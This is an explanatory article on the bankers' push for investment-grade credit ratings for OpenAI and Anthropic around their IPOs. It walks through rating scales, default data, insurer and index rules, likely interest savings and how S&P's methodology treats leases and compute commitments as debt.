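# The push for investment-grade credit ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic

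## What did the bankers ask for, and what is an investment-grade rating?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both filed in 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. On September 8 the Financial Times reported that banks advising the two companies were lobbying the main credit rating agencies to rate both of them investment grade. A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Investment grade is the upper part of the scale, BBB- or higher. Companies with that rating pay less interest and can borrow from many more lenders, and both companies need very large sums for chips and data centers.

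GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, a commentary published the same day, identified the banks as Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. It added that the bankers wanted the ratings once the companies had listed. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) could give the impression that the ratings would come before the listings, but it was the talks that came before. By the time of the ratings, each company would have the money from its share sale and its accounts would be public.

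A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*, reports that bankers were lobbying S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The bankers granted that AI technology changes quickly and requires very high early spending on computing, but they pointed to fast-growing revenue, large cash reserves and strong demand. The revenue growth is hard to dispute. GlobalCapital put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. But companies repay loans out of free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after spending on buildings and equipment, and the AI business had not produced much of it so far.

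The September accounts all seem to derive from one newspaper story. *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, an October article by the journalist 许, repeated that the two companies' bankers had lobbied the big agencies, but it relied largely on documents obtained by the Financial Times, so it adds little independent support. No agency had made a decision in September. A week before the newspaper story appeared, S&P analysts wrote about the AI sector in general that "capex is rising faster than we anticipated", as quoted by Semafor (capex is capital expenditure, here mostly chips and data centers). They also found that the financing was growing more complicated and less transparent, with returns years away. The analysts were not judging either company, but their comments don't suggest that S&P would be lenient.

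### Bonds, agencies and the scale

A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The company that issues it gets the money at once, pays interest on fixed dates, and repays the full sum at the end, often five, ten or thirty years later. If the company becomes ten times as valuable, its shareholders gain, but its bondholders still receive only what the contract promised. If it fails, the bondholders may lose most of their money. Lenders therefore focus much more on the risk of failure than on the potential for growth, and rating agencies judge a company from the lender's point of view.

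A company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars from shareholders may still want to borrow, because new shares give away a slice of all future profits, while a bond costs a fixed rate of interest and ends when the company repays it. The bills are also too big for share sales alone. Anthropic's prospectus listed $900.9 billion of commitments running to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX had already used both sources of money in June, when it raised $86 billion in its IPO and went to the bond market for another $20 billion ten days later.

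Few lenders can study thousands of borrowers themselves, so rating agencies do much of that work for them. The three main agencies are S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, and there are smaller firms such as Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA). S&P Global, the parent of S&P Global Ratings, describes a rating as an opinion about whether an issuer is able and willing to pay in full and on time. In its definitions, S&P Global Ratings (2025) warns that it does not audit the information it receives, takes on no duty to verify it, and does not mean its ratings as advice to buy or sell.

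The agencies write these opinions as letters. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the best, down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. S&P and Fitch add a plus or a minus for finer steps, and Moody's adds a number from 1 to 3. Each step is a notch. The stretch that matters for OpenAI and Anthropic is the middle:

| Grade | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | A1 | A+ | A+ |
| Investment grade | A2 | A | A |
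| Investment grade | A3 | A- | A- |
| Investment grade | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| Investment grade | Baa2 | BBB | BBB |
| Investment grade (lowest) | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- |
| Speculative grade (highest) | Ba1 | BB+ | BB+ |
| Speculative grade | Ba2 | BB | BB |
| Speculative grade | Ba3 | BB- | BB- |
| Speculative grade | B1 | B+ | B+ |
| Speculative grade | B2 | B | B |
| Speculative grade | B3 | B- | B- |

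Investors also call speculative grade "high yield" or "junk". Under S&P Global Ratings' definitions, a company rated A has a strong capacity to meet its financial commitments. A BBB company has an adequate capacity, which bad economic conditions are more likely to weaken. A BB company "faces major ongoing uncertainties" that could leave it unable to pay. A B company can pay now, but bad conditions would probably make it unable or unwilling to. Agencies usually add a positive, negative or stable outlook to show which way the rating may move. S&P's outlooks generally cover up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year for speculative-grade borrowers.

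### How much riskier is the lower side of the line?

The agencies publish data on how often the companies they rate default. The figures below, from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), show the average share of companies in each rating category that defaulted within one, five and seven years. They cover companies worldwide from 1981 to 2024.

| Rating at the start | Within one year | Within five years | Within seven years |
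|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.41% | 0.71% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.42% | 2.15% |
| BB | 0.56% | 6.00% | 8.50% |
| B | 2.93% | 16.37% | 20.23% |

From BBB to BB, across the investment-grade line, the default rate roughly quadruples, whichever column one picks. (The percentages are shares of all the companies that started with the rating. Nearly a quarter of the BBB companies and about a third of the BB companies no longer had any S&P rating five years on.)

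That fourfold jump is between whole categories, each three notches wide, while BBB- and BB+ are only one notch apart. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) cites a newer edition of the S&P study, with data up to 2025, that puts the five-year default rate at 2.31% for BBB- alone and 0.41% for A-. The bottom notch of investment grade therefore looks a good deal riskier than BBB as a whole, at 1.42%. S&P calculates the BBB- and BBB figures differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that risk rises gradually through the BBB notches and into BB. The sudden change at the investment-grade line has more to do with the rules lenders follow than with the odds of default.

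"Junk" also covers a wide range of companies, and most defaults happen at the bottom of it. First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) reports that Moody's put the default rate for all speculative-grade borrowers at 4.3% in the year to May 2026, close to the historical average of 4.2%. That rate would be far too high an estimate of Anthropic's risk if the company were rated near the top of the speculative range. S&P Global Ratings counted 130 companies that had a rating in January 2024 and defaulted that year, and 97 of them had started the year rated CCC or below. Only 0.17% of BB companies defaulted that year.

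These are averages over good and bad years. In 2009, after the financial crisis, 9.89% of speculative-grade companies defaulted, against 0.33% of investment-grade companies. A company first rated below investment grade can also move up later. In an average year, about 4% of BB companies rose to BBB and about 3% of BBB companies fell to BB. Of the companies that started at BB, about 12% were rated BBB five years later.

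How far this applies to OpenAI or Anthropic is uncertain. The record mostly covers companies whose lines of business lenders had watched for years, and GlobalCapital calls the two companies' business models unprecedented.

### The rating of a company, the rating of a debt, and private ratings

A default means that a borrower has missed a payment or pushed its lenders into accepting worse terms. Lenders may still recover some or all of their money. Sheridan gives the example of AxsessToday, an unrated company that defaulted in late 2018. Investors in its secured bonds, which carried a claim on particular assets, got all their capital back, while investors in its unsecured bonds got about 34%.

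Agencies rate companies and individual debts separately because lenders to the same company can fare differently. An issuer rating is an opinion of the company as a whole and leaves out the terms of any particular loan. An issue rating is an opinion of one debt, and it also considers the collateral, who gets paid first in a bankruptcy, and whether a stronger company has guaranteed the payments. A company below investment grade can therefore have investment-grade debt if somebody with better credit guarantees it. In Anthropic's $35 billion deal to finance chips, the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, and only about $4.4 billion depended directly on Anthropic's own credit, 许 reported. In September, the bankers wanted good ratings for the companies themselves.

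Agencies publish many of their ratings, but some stay private between the agency, the company and the lenders in a particular deal. Outsiders can therefore miss a lot. According to S&P Global Ratings, the only company that began 2024 at investment grade and defaulted during the year had a confidential rating.

Anthropic, too, already had a private rating while its bankers were lobbying. In June 2026, in preparation for the $35 billion chip deal, KBRA gave the company an issuer rating of BB+ with a stable outlook. BB+ is one notch below investment grade, which is what the bankers wanted from the other agencies. News of the lobbying broke in September, but the public learned of KBRA's rating only in October, when the Financial Times saw the documents. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026) also covers the disclosure.

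KBRA's opinion should be read with caution, because KBRA worked from a limited set of figures that did not include Anthropic's free cash flow, and its opinion does not bind the larger agencies. 许 expected Moody's, S&P and Fitch to decide Anthropic's official rating after the listing.

### Where the two listings stand

The bankers' request depended on the companies going public, and the two have moved at different speeds.

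- June 1, 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A confidential filing lets the SEC review the documents before the public can read them.
- June 8: OpenAI followed a week later, by the dates in Bloomberg Tax's *Can OpenAI and Anthropic Deliver on IPO Hype?* (2026). It filed with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as its banks, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, reported.
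- September 8: The Financial Times published its story about the lobbying.
- October 26: Anthropic filed publicly, which opened its accounts and contracts to outside investors.
- November: Anthropic listed, in a record IPO. By November 23 Wall Street expected a junk rating for its debt, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Seyfferth (2026), in *Anthropic-Schulden*, summarized.

OpenAI has pushed back its stock market listing. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Less than a week after the story about the ratings, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune that this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and he gave work on safety and alignment as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules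 out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). According to the headline of Fortune's own article, the markets were not the reason (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

On November 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a Wall Street Journal conference in California that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI was still private in early December. The agencies' answer therefore matters in practice for Anthropic now, while a listed OpenAI could be rated in 2027 at the earliest.

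## What would an investment-grade rating change for a company?

鲍's *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* cites the Financial Times as reporting that the bankers were aiming for BBB-, the same S&P rating as the software company Oracle. That rating would let OpenAI and Anthropic sell bonds to insurers, banks and other cautious investors. These investors have different reasons for caring whether a bond is rated BBB- or BB+.

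### Insurers

An insurer invests its customers' premiums, mostly in bonds, until it has to pay claims. US regulators make it hold capital against those bonds, meaning money that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before policyholders suffer any. The riskier the bond, the more capital the insurer needs. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators set common standards, adopted these charges for life insurers in 2021:

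| Rating of the bond | Capital charge | Capital on $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | 1.261% | $1.26 million |
| BBB | 1.523% | $1.52 million |
| BBB- | 2.168% | $2.17 million |
| BB+ | 3.151% | $3.15 million |
| BB | 4.537% | $4.54 million |
| BB- | 6.017% | $6.02 million |

(These are base charges. The full formula adjusts them for tax, for the number of borrowers in the portfolio and for the insurer's other risks.)

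Insurers must hold about three times as much capital against a BB bond as against a BBB bond. But crossing the investment-grade line, from BBB- to BB+, raises the requirement by just under one percentage point of the bond's value, less than the next step down, from BB+ to BB. If an insurer's owners want a 10% annual return on their capital, the extra capital for a BB+ bond costs about 0.1 percentage points of yield a year. Insurers usually hold several times the minimum, so the true cost may be a few tenths of a point. An insurer that wanted to buy Anthropic's bonds at BB+ could ask for that much more interest.

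Limits on how much insurers can hold are harder to get around. An NAIC model regulation, which states adopt in varying forms, caps all bonds below investment grade at 20% of an insurer's assets and the bonds of any single BB company at 1%. Most insurers choose to stay far below the overall cap. In recent years, about 95% of the bonds US insurers held were investment grade. These limits are manageable for a borrower that wants $1 billion, but for one that wants $50 billion, the 1% cap and insurers' caution matter much more than the capital charge.

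### Pension funds and bond indexes

Pension funds often hire outside managers to buy bonds under a written mandate that sets a minimum rating. If the minimum is BBB-, the manager cannot buy a BB+ bond, even if it looks attractive. Some mandates allow a small share of junk bonds, and some funds hire separate managers to buy them, but those allocations are much smaller.

Many other funds copy or measure themselves against a bond index, a published list of bonds that meet fixed rules. The main Bloomberg index of US corporate bonds uses the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, or the lower one if only two agencies rate a bond. A company therefore qualifies with two ratings of BBB- and one of BB+, but not with only one of each. That gives bankers good reason to seek ratings from all three agencies. Once a large new bond is in the index, funds that track the index have to buy some,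 whatever their managers think of AI.

### How much money is on each side of the line?

Published figures for the US investment-grade market include $8.6 trillion and $11.7 trillion, which almost certainly count different things. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body, put all US corporate bonds, including junk, at a little over $11 trillion at the end of 2024, so the larger figure probably covers the whole corporate market. The smaller one is about what a bond index would give, since indexes leave out junk, small issues and bonds that are about to mature. It is the safer figure for the pool that a BBB- rating would open.

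The US junk bond market was worth roughly $1.4 trillion in 2025, about a sixth of the smaller figure for the investment-grade market. Bonds worth $50 billion would be 0.6% of the investment-grade market but 3.6% of the junk market. Some widely used junk indexes cap any one company at 2% to keep funds from depending too heavily on a single borrower. In a $1.4 trillion market that cap is $28 billion, so funds that follow a capped index would have no automatic reason to buy the other $22 billion.

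Past deals show the same difference in scale. The telephone company Verizon sold $49 billion of investment-grade bonds at once in 2013. SpaceX sought $20 billion in June 2026 and sold $25 billion, according to *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (董, 2026). In the junk market, the French cable company Numericable set a record in 2014 by selling about $11 billion. US junk borrowers together sold around $300 billion of bonds in 2024, so a $50 billion sale would have equaled a sixth of that year's total.

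AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing so much that the junk market would struggle to absorb it. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) puts AI-related debt issuance at $705 billion by late November, about half the value of all US junk bonds outstanding. An AI company without an investment-grade rating can still raise large sums, but it probably has to split its borrowing into separate deals, offer collateral or find a stronger company to guarantee the debt.

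### What would the rating save in interest?

On October 20, 2026 the average yield was 8.21% on a broad index of US junk bonds and 5.91% on the matching investment-grade index, as EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026) reported. The gap was 2.30 percentage points, or 230 basis points. Take a company with $50 billion of bonds:

- At 8.21% it would pay $4.105 billion a year.
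- At 5.91% it would pay $2.955 billion.
- The difference is $1.15 billion a year.

The gap in spreads, which measure each bond against a government bond of similar length, was slightly wider at 246 basis points. That would make the difference $1.23 billion. (The two gaps differ partly because junk bonds tend to mature sooner, so investors compare them with shorter government bonds.)

Both figures are too high for OpenAI and Anthropic. The junk index includes companies rated B and CCC, which are much more likely to default than one rated BB+, and the investment-grade index includes many companies rated A or better. For most of 2025, BB bonds paid less than one percentage point more than BBB bonds. With a gap of 0.75 points, a company would save $375 million a year on $50 billion of debt. The saving could be smaller still between BB+ and BBB-, which are only one notch apart.

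So a realistic saving is between a few hundred million dollars and perhaps $1 billion a year. Even $1.15 billion would be less than 2% of Anthropic's $65 billion of annualized revenue. The interest saved is useful, but a company that wants to borrow many tens of billions of dollars would benefit more from having more investors willing to buy its debt.

Investment-grade borrowers also have steadier access to money when markets fall, which matters to a company with bills due every quarter. When the S&P 500 share index fell nearly 10% in the autumn, investment-grade spreads rose by only 11 basis points, while spreads on CCC bonds passed 1,200 basis points, EconoTimes reported. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to start near CCC, so this comparison overstates the difference for them.

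The rating doesn't set the interest rate, however. SpaceX's bonds fell in price after the June sale, and by September they traded at wider spreads than their rating implied, as 鲍 noted. Investors who are allowed to buy investment-grade bonds can still demand interest close to what junk bonds pay. If they treated a newly rated AI company the same way, the company would have more potential buyers but get only part of the saving on interest.

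### Anthropic's $15 billion credit line

Anthropic already has one contract whose terms depend on its rating, a $15 billion revolving credit facility completed in September 2026. This is a bank credit line that Anthropic can draw on, repay and draw on again for five years. It replaced a line that Anthropic received in 2025, which The Information, a technology news site, reported was $2.5 billion.

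The interest is a benchmark rate plus a margin that falls as the rating rises. 董 gives the margin as 75 basis points at an A rating and 125 at BBB-. If Anthropic drew the full $15 billion for a year, the margin would cost it $112.5 million at A and $187.5 million at BBB-, a difference of $75 million. But A is four notches above BBB- and five above KBRA's rating of Anthropic, so the company is a long way from getting the A margin. Companies also tend to keep most of such a credit line undrawn as a reserve, and they pay only a small fee on the unused part.

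The clause on security matters more. The banks now have guarantees and a claim on collateral, but they would lose both if at least two of the main agencies rated Anthropic investment grade, subject to conditions in the contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the credit agreement is one of the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its prospectus.

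That clause also matters to future bondholders. While the banks hold collateral, they rank ahead of investors in unsecured bonds if the company fails. Releasing the collateral makes the two groups' claims much closer to equal, so unsecured bonds become safer and easier to sell. The company can also pledge or sell the assets freely again.

An investment-grade rating can release a company's collateral, as it did for Ford. In 2006 the carmaker borrowed more than $23 billion and pledged most of its US assets, including its blue oval trademark. The lenders agreed to release the collateral once two of the three main agencies rated Ford investment grade. Fitch did so in April 2012 and Moody's in May, and Ford got its trademark back. S&P followed more than a year later.

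The low margins on Anthropic's credit line are weak evidence of what lenders in general think of the company. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Morgan Stanley led the facility, joined by Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. The Information points out that banks that lend before an IPO often earn fees by working on the share sale as well. They can accept a thin margin on the loan because of those fees, which a pension fund buying a bond would not receive.

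### What happens when a company loses the rating?

Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a "fallen angel". Suppose two agencies cut a company from BBB- to BB+. At the end of the month its bonds leave the investment-grade index, and funds that track the index sell. Managers whose mandates forbid junk also sell, though many mandates give them some months to do so. Insurers can usually keep the bonds they own, since the limits on how much junk they can hold apply to new purchases, but they need about 45% more capital against them. The sellers have to find buyers in the junk market, which is a sixth the size of the investment-grade market, and the price falls until enough junk investors are willing to buy.

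A 2011 study by Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad measured this pressure in bonds that fell to junk. Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell. The bonds most exposed to such selling dropped in price and later recovered part of the loss. The recovery suggests that the rules caused some of the drop, since a change in default risk alone would have left the price down.

A lower bond price doesn't by itself cost the company anything, because the interest on existing bonds is fixed. Costs reach the company by other routes:

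- **Step-up clauses.** Some bonds pay extra interest after a downgrade to junk, commonly 0.25 points for each notch. On $50 billion of such bonds, one notch would cost $125 million a year.
- **New borrowing.** Each bond that matures has to be replaced at the going rate for junk, from fewer lenders.
- **Demands for security.** Suppliers, landlords and trading partners may have the right to ask for cash deposits or bank guarantees. Some credit agreements also restore collateral that the lenders had released.

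Demands for security can be the most dangerous of these, because they take cash when the company is short of it. The energy trader Enron had about $3.9 billion of debt with clauses that a junk rating would trigger. S&P cut Enron to junk on November 28, 2001, and the company filed for bankruptcy four days later. Enron had hidden losses for years and would probably have failed anyway, but the clauses sped up its collapse.

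Ford went through a milder version. S&P and Moody's cut its ratings on the same day in March 2020, and Ford, which had around $36 billion of bonds, lost its investment-grade status. Three weeks later it borrowed $8 billion at rates between 8.5% and 9.625%. The downgrade explains only part of those rates, because the pandemic had also shut Ford's factories. S&P did not restore the investment-grade rating until October 2023.

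### Why losing an early rating can hurt more than waiting for one

Two hypothetical versions of the same AI company illustrate the difference. In the first, the agencies initially rate it BB+. Junk-bond investors buy its bonds knowing the risk, but their market is small, which limits the company's debt to, say, $20 billion. If business goes badly and the rating falls a notch to BB, the bonds lose some value, but the same investors can keep them. If business goes well, the company gets an investment-grade rating a few years later and attracts new buyers.

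In the second version, the agencies first rate the company BBB-. It quickly sells $50 billion of bonds to insurers, pension funds and index funds, and signs contracts for chips and data centers, assuming it can borrow more at the same interest rate. Then growth slows and the agencies cut the rating one notch, to below investment grade. Many of its lenders now want to sell at once. The company still has to make the payments in its contracts, and it has to refinance more than twice as much debt as in the first version, in a market barely big enough for a borrower of that size.

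A company rated BBB- would lose its investment-grade status if it were downgraded by one notch. In an average year, 3% of all companies in the BBB category fall to BB, and the share is presumably higher among those rated BBB-.

There is still a good argument for taking an early rating. A company that sells thirty-year bonds at BBB- keeps the low interest rate for all thirty years, even if it falls to junk a year later, unless the bonds have step-up clauses that raise the rate after a downgrade. Investors, including pension funds, take most of the loss. *Rating-Agenturen riskieren den nächsten Vertrauensbruch* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, warned that good ratings for the American AI companies would shake trust in the agencies again. An early rating helps a company most if it borrows for long periods and keeps enough cash to go several years without new loans. The rating does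 the most harm if the company uses it to take on commitments it can pay for only with more cheap borrowing.

Waiting for an investment-grade rating also means paying more interest. Netflix funded years of films and series with junk bonds and reached investment grade at S&P only in 2021, after its subscriptions had begun to cover its spending. Its debt was small compared with what AI companies need for chips. Anthropic has some time to decide because its IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

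## How do rating agencies judge a company that grows fast and spends heavily?

S&P publishes its method for rating companies, so anyone with a company's accounts and a forecast can estimate its rating. Under S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2024), analysts score the business and its debts separately, look up the two scores in a grid, and then adjust the result. S&P's *Sector-Specific Corporate Methodology* (2025) adds guidance for 41 sectors.

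### Business risk

S&P scores business risk from 1 (excellent) to 6 (vulnerable). Analysts begin with industry and country risk. Country risk makes no difference for a US company, so they combine the industry's score with an assessment of the company's competitive position, which covers its advantages over rivals, the size and variety of its business, its efficiency and its profitability.

S&P's assessment of profitability includes how steady profits are, which it measures from at least seven years of annual results. OpenAI has sold ChatGPT subscriptions only since 2023, and Anthropic has existed only since 2021. For companies this young, analysts use the record of a similar company or, if they find no good match, rely on their own expectations. Bankers present fast growth as a strength, but analysts can mark down a company that grows much faster than its industry, because S&P considers such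 growth often unsustainable or the result of a risky strategy. Profitability can move the competitive position score by only one category.

### Three ratios and their thresholds

S&P then scores financial risk from 1 (minimal) to 6 (highly leveraged), mainly by comparing debt with earnings and cash. S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2019), a separate document on ratios, defines the terms. EBITDA is revenue minus operating costs, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Funds from operations (FFO) is what remains of EBITDA after the company has paid interest and tax in cash. Debt includes leases and some guarantees, minus the cash the company can easily get at. The main ratios are:

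- Debt to EBITDA = adjusted debt ÷ EBITDA
- FFO to debt = (EBITDA − cash interest − cash taxes) ÷ adjusted debt
- Free cash flow to debt = (cash from operations − capital expenditure) ÷ adjusted debt

These are the thresholds for most industries. S&P has easier ones for very stable businesses such as regulated utilities.

| Financial risk | Debt to EBITDA | FFO to debt | Free cash flow to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
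| 1. Minimal | under 1.5 | over 60% | over 40% |
| 2. Modest | 1.5 to 2 | 45% to 60% | 25% to 40% |
| 3. Intermediate | 2 to 3 | 30% to 45% | 15% to 25% |
| 4. Significant | 3 to 4 | 20% to 30% | 10% to 15% |
| 5. Aggressive | 4 to 5 | 12% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
| 6. Highly leveraged | over 5 | under 12% | under 5% |

Debt to EBITDA and FFO to debt give a first score, which free cash flow can then move by one category. If revenue grows by more than 8% a year after inflation, analysts usually concentrate on FFO, because free cash flow swings with each year's investment. If capital expenditure is more than 10% of sales, they give free cash flow more weight, because EBITDA can make such a company look healthier than it is. An AI company that builds its own data centers fits both descriptions, so its score depends a lot on how analysts weigh FFO against free cash flow.

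The ratios are mostly forecasts. S&P normally gives 75% of the weight to the current year and the next two. If it expects negative cash flow to weaken the company, it can ignore the past and weight those three years 30%, 40% and 30%. In a high-risk industry, it generally uses only the current year and the next one, weighted equally. If a company expects its big profits in two years' time, they count under the first two weightings but not the third.

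Analysts also consider how far EBITDA could fall in a bad period. They usually make the financial score one category worse if it could fall by about 30%, and two if it could fall by about 50%. They reduce or skip this adjustment when the forecast already assumes hard times.

### From the grid to the rating

The two scores together give a starting point, which S&P calls the anchor:

| Business risk | Minimal debt risk | Modest | Intermediate | Significant | Aggressive | Highly leveraged |
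|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | AAA/AA+ | AA | A+/A | A- | BBB | BBB-/BB+ |
| Strong | AA/AA- | A+/A | A-/BBB+ | BBB | BB+ | BB |
| Satisfactory | A/A- | BBB+ | BBB/BBB- | BBB-/BB+ | BB | B+ |
| Fair | BBB/BBB- | BBB- | BB+ | BB | BB- | B |
| Weak | BB+ | BB+ | BB | BB- | B+ | B/B- |
| Vulnerable | BB- | BB- | BB-/B+ | B+ | B | B- |

A weak business starts at BB+ or lower even if it has almost no debt. A fair business starts at investment grade only if its debt stays below about twice its EBITDA, while an excellent one can owe more than four times its EBITDA and still start at BBB. For OpenAI and Anthropic, how the agencies judge the business may therefore matter as much as how much the companies borrow.

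The adjustments that follow can lower a rating more easily than they can raise it:

- Diversification adds up to two notches, but only for conglomerates with at least three substantial lines of business. A company that mainly sells AI models would get nothing.
- Capital structure covers risks such as too much debt falling due at once. S&P expects it to make no difference for most companies.
- Financial policy adds one notch at most. It can take away up to three if managers or owners seem likely to borrow more than the forecast assumes.
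- Liquidity is whether the company has enough cash and credit for its coming payments. If liquidity is less than adequate, the rating cannot be higher than BB+.
- Good management and governance add nothing to an investment-grade starting point, but bad governance takes away two notches or more. Analysts look, for example, at whether a controlling owner could make decisions that hurt lenders.

Finally, analysts compare the company with similar ones and can move the result one notch either way. S&P expects to make this adjustment often, so a company that is at BB+ before the comparison still has a realistic chance of BBB-.

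Moody's and Fitch look at much the same things. Moody's has a separate scorecard for each industry, with a set weight for each factor. The agencies also prefer slightly different ratios, as Lapson (2022) showed in testimony about the Texas power company Oncor. S&P relied on FFO to debt, Fitch on debt to FFO, and Moody's on operating cash flow before changes in working capital, divided by debt. Two other differences could matter more for an AI company. Moody's main debt ratios generally don't subtract cash, so money raised in an IPO improves them less. In most industries, Fitch treats rent as an operating cost and leaves leases out of debt.

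### When does a lease or a purchase contract count as debt?

A company that leases a data center for ten years owes ten years of rent. US accounting rules therefore put the lease on the balance sheet, and S&P and Moody's count it as debt. The amount is smaller than the total rent because later payments are worth less today. At a discount rate of 7%, which S&P uses for companies that keep leases off the balance sheet, ten yearly payments of $1 billion count as about $7 billion of debt.

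A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant gets control of the building, which can be two or three years after signing. This is reasonable for one building, because the tenant has nothing to pay for until the landlord delivers it. But when companies sign leases much faster than landlords can build, this treatment keeps large commitments off the balance sheet.

Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), added up the leases of five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers: Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2025 they had committed to $969 billion of future rent. Leases that had not started made up $662 billion of it, which was more than all the debt Moody's then counted for the five companies. (The $662 billion is total rent, so the eventual addition to debt would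 be smaller.)

Short leases leave more of a company's potential obligations out of its accounts. Data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but some now run for about as long as the chips last, with options to renew. The accounts include a renewal only if the company is reasonably certain to renew. Meta, for example, signed a four-year lease on a data center campus, starting in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion and options to stay for up to 20 years. It also promised to cover part of the loss if it left and the campus had fallen in value. That guarantee starts at about $28 billion and shrinks over time. Meta recorded no liability for it because it did not consider a payment probable. But Meta must either stay and pay more rent or leave and risk paying on the guarantee, so Moody's may count as debt an amount that Meta's accounts leave out. S&P took a different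 view of such deals, according to IFR, a financial news service.

Contracts to buy computing are harder to classify. S&P generally does not count a promise to buy undelivered goods or services as debt, because the supplier still has to provide them. But under S&P Global Ratings' guidance to *Corporate Methodology* (2019), analysts may count a take-or-pay contract as debt if the buyer must pay a minimum whatever happens. In rare cases they also adjust for a service contract that works like a lease, which could apply to a company that reserves particular chips for several years.

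The same chips can therefore affect a rating differently depending on how a company pays for them. If it borrows to buy them, its debt goes up at once. If it leases them, the debt appears when the lease starts. If it rents them as a cloud service, it may never record any debt, but the bills reduce EBITDA every year. KBRA argued in August that analysts should separate obligations that work like debt from those that pay for operations and capacity, and from guarantees that may never cost anything.

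The amounts have grown quickly. By September, Moody's had counted about $2.8 trillion of AI-related obligations off the balance sheets of the same five companies, 杨 reported in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍*. These included more than $1 trillion in leases that had not started, $1.57 trillion in purchase commitments and $137 billion in guarantees. Moody's noted that not all of this would turn into cash payments.

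Oracle's rating gives some idea of how much of a company's future leases S&P counts as debt. S&P cut the rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the agency had added $260 billion of future leases to its debt calculation. S&P can't have added the full amount at once. An analysis published by Euronext put Oracle's reported debt at $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times EBITDA. Adding $260 billion would raise the ratio to about 13, but S&P forecast about 4.5 for the fiscal year ending in May 2027. S&P most likely adds each lease around the time it starts, between fiscal 2027 and 2029, and expects earnings to grow along with the debt.

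### The same company rated twice

A hypothetical AI company shows how much these choices can matter. It has $40 billion of loans and leases that have started, and $10 billion of cash. It earns $12 billion of EBITDA a year and pays $2 billion in interest and taxes, so its FFO is $10 billion. It has also signed $120 billion of contracts for computing capacity it will start using in later years. S&P rates its business satisfactory.

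In the first version, analysts leave the $120 billion out of debt. In the second, they treat a fifth of it, $24 billion, as debt.

| | Commitments left out | A fifth counted |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and started leases | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Minus cash | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Plus compute commitments | $0 | $24 billion |
| Adjusted debt | $30 billion | $54 billion |
| Debt to EBITDA | 2.5 | 4.5 |
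| FFO to debt | 33% | 19% |
| Financial risk | Intermediate | Aggressive |
| Starting point | BBB or BBB- | BB |

The company drops two or three notches and loses investment grade, although its business and contracts are the same. If analysts counted all $120 billion, debt would be 12.5 times EBITDA and the starting point would be B+. No agency is likely to count the full amount of contracts that suppliers have yet to fulfill. But counting just over $20 billion, about a sixth of the total, would put both ratios in the aggressive range.

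Growth can undo much of this. Suppose the new capacity doubles EBITDA to $24 billion next year and debt stays at $54 billion. Debt to EBITDA falls to 2.25, and the average over the two years is about 3.4. That counts as significant risk and gives a starting point of BBB- or BB+, on the border between investment grade and speculative grade. The rating would then depend on whether S&P believed the forecast. Debt would probably rise too, because more of the leases would start.

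The table also leaves out two steps that would probably lower the rating. If the company's operations bring in $9 billion of cash and it spends $15 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is negative $6 billion. If analysts gave that shortfall enough weight to lower the financial score by one category, the first version would start at BBB- or BB+ and the second at B+. The possibility of a 30% fall in EBITDA could lower the score by another category. So even a company that keeps all its compute commitments out of debt can miss investment grade if S&P considers its earnings unstable.

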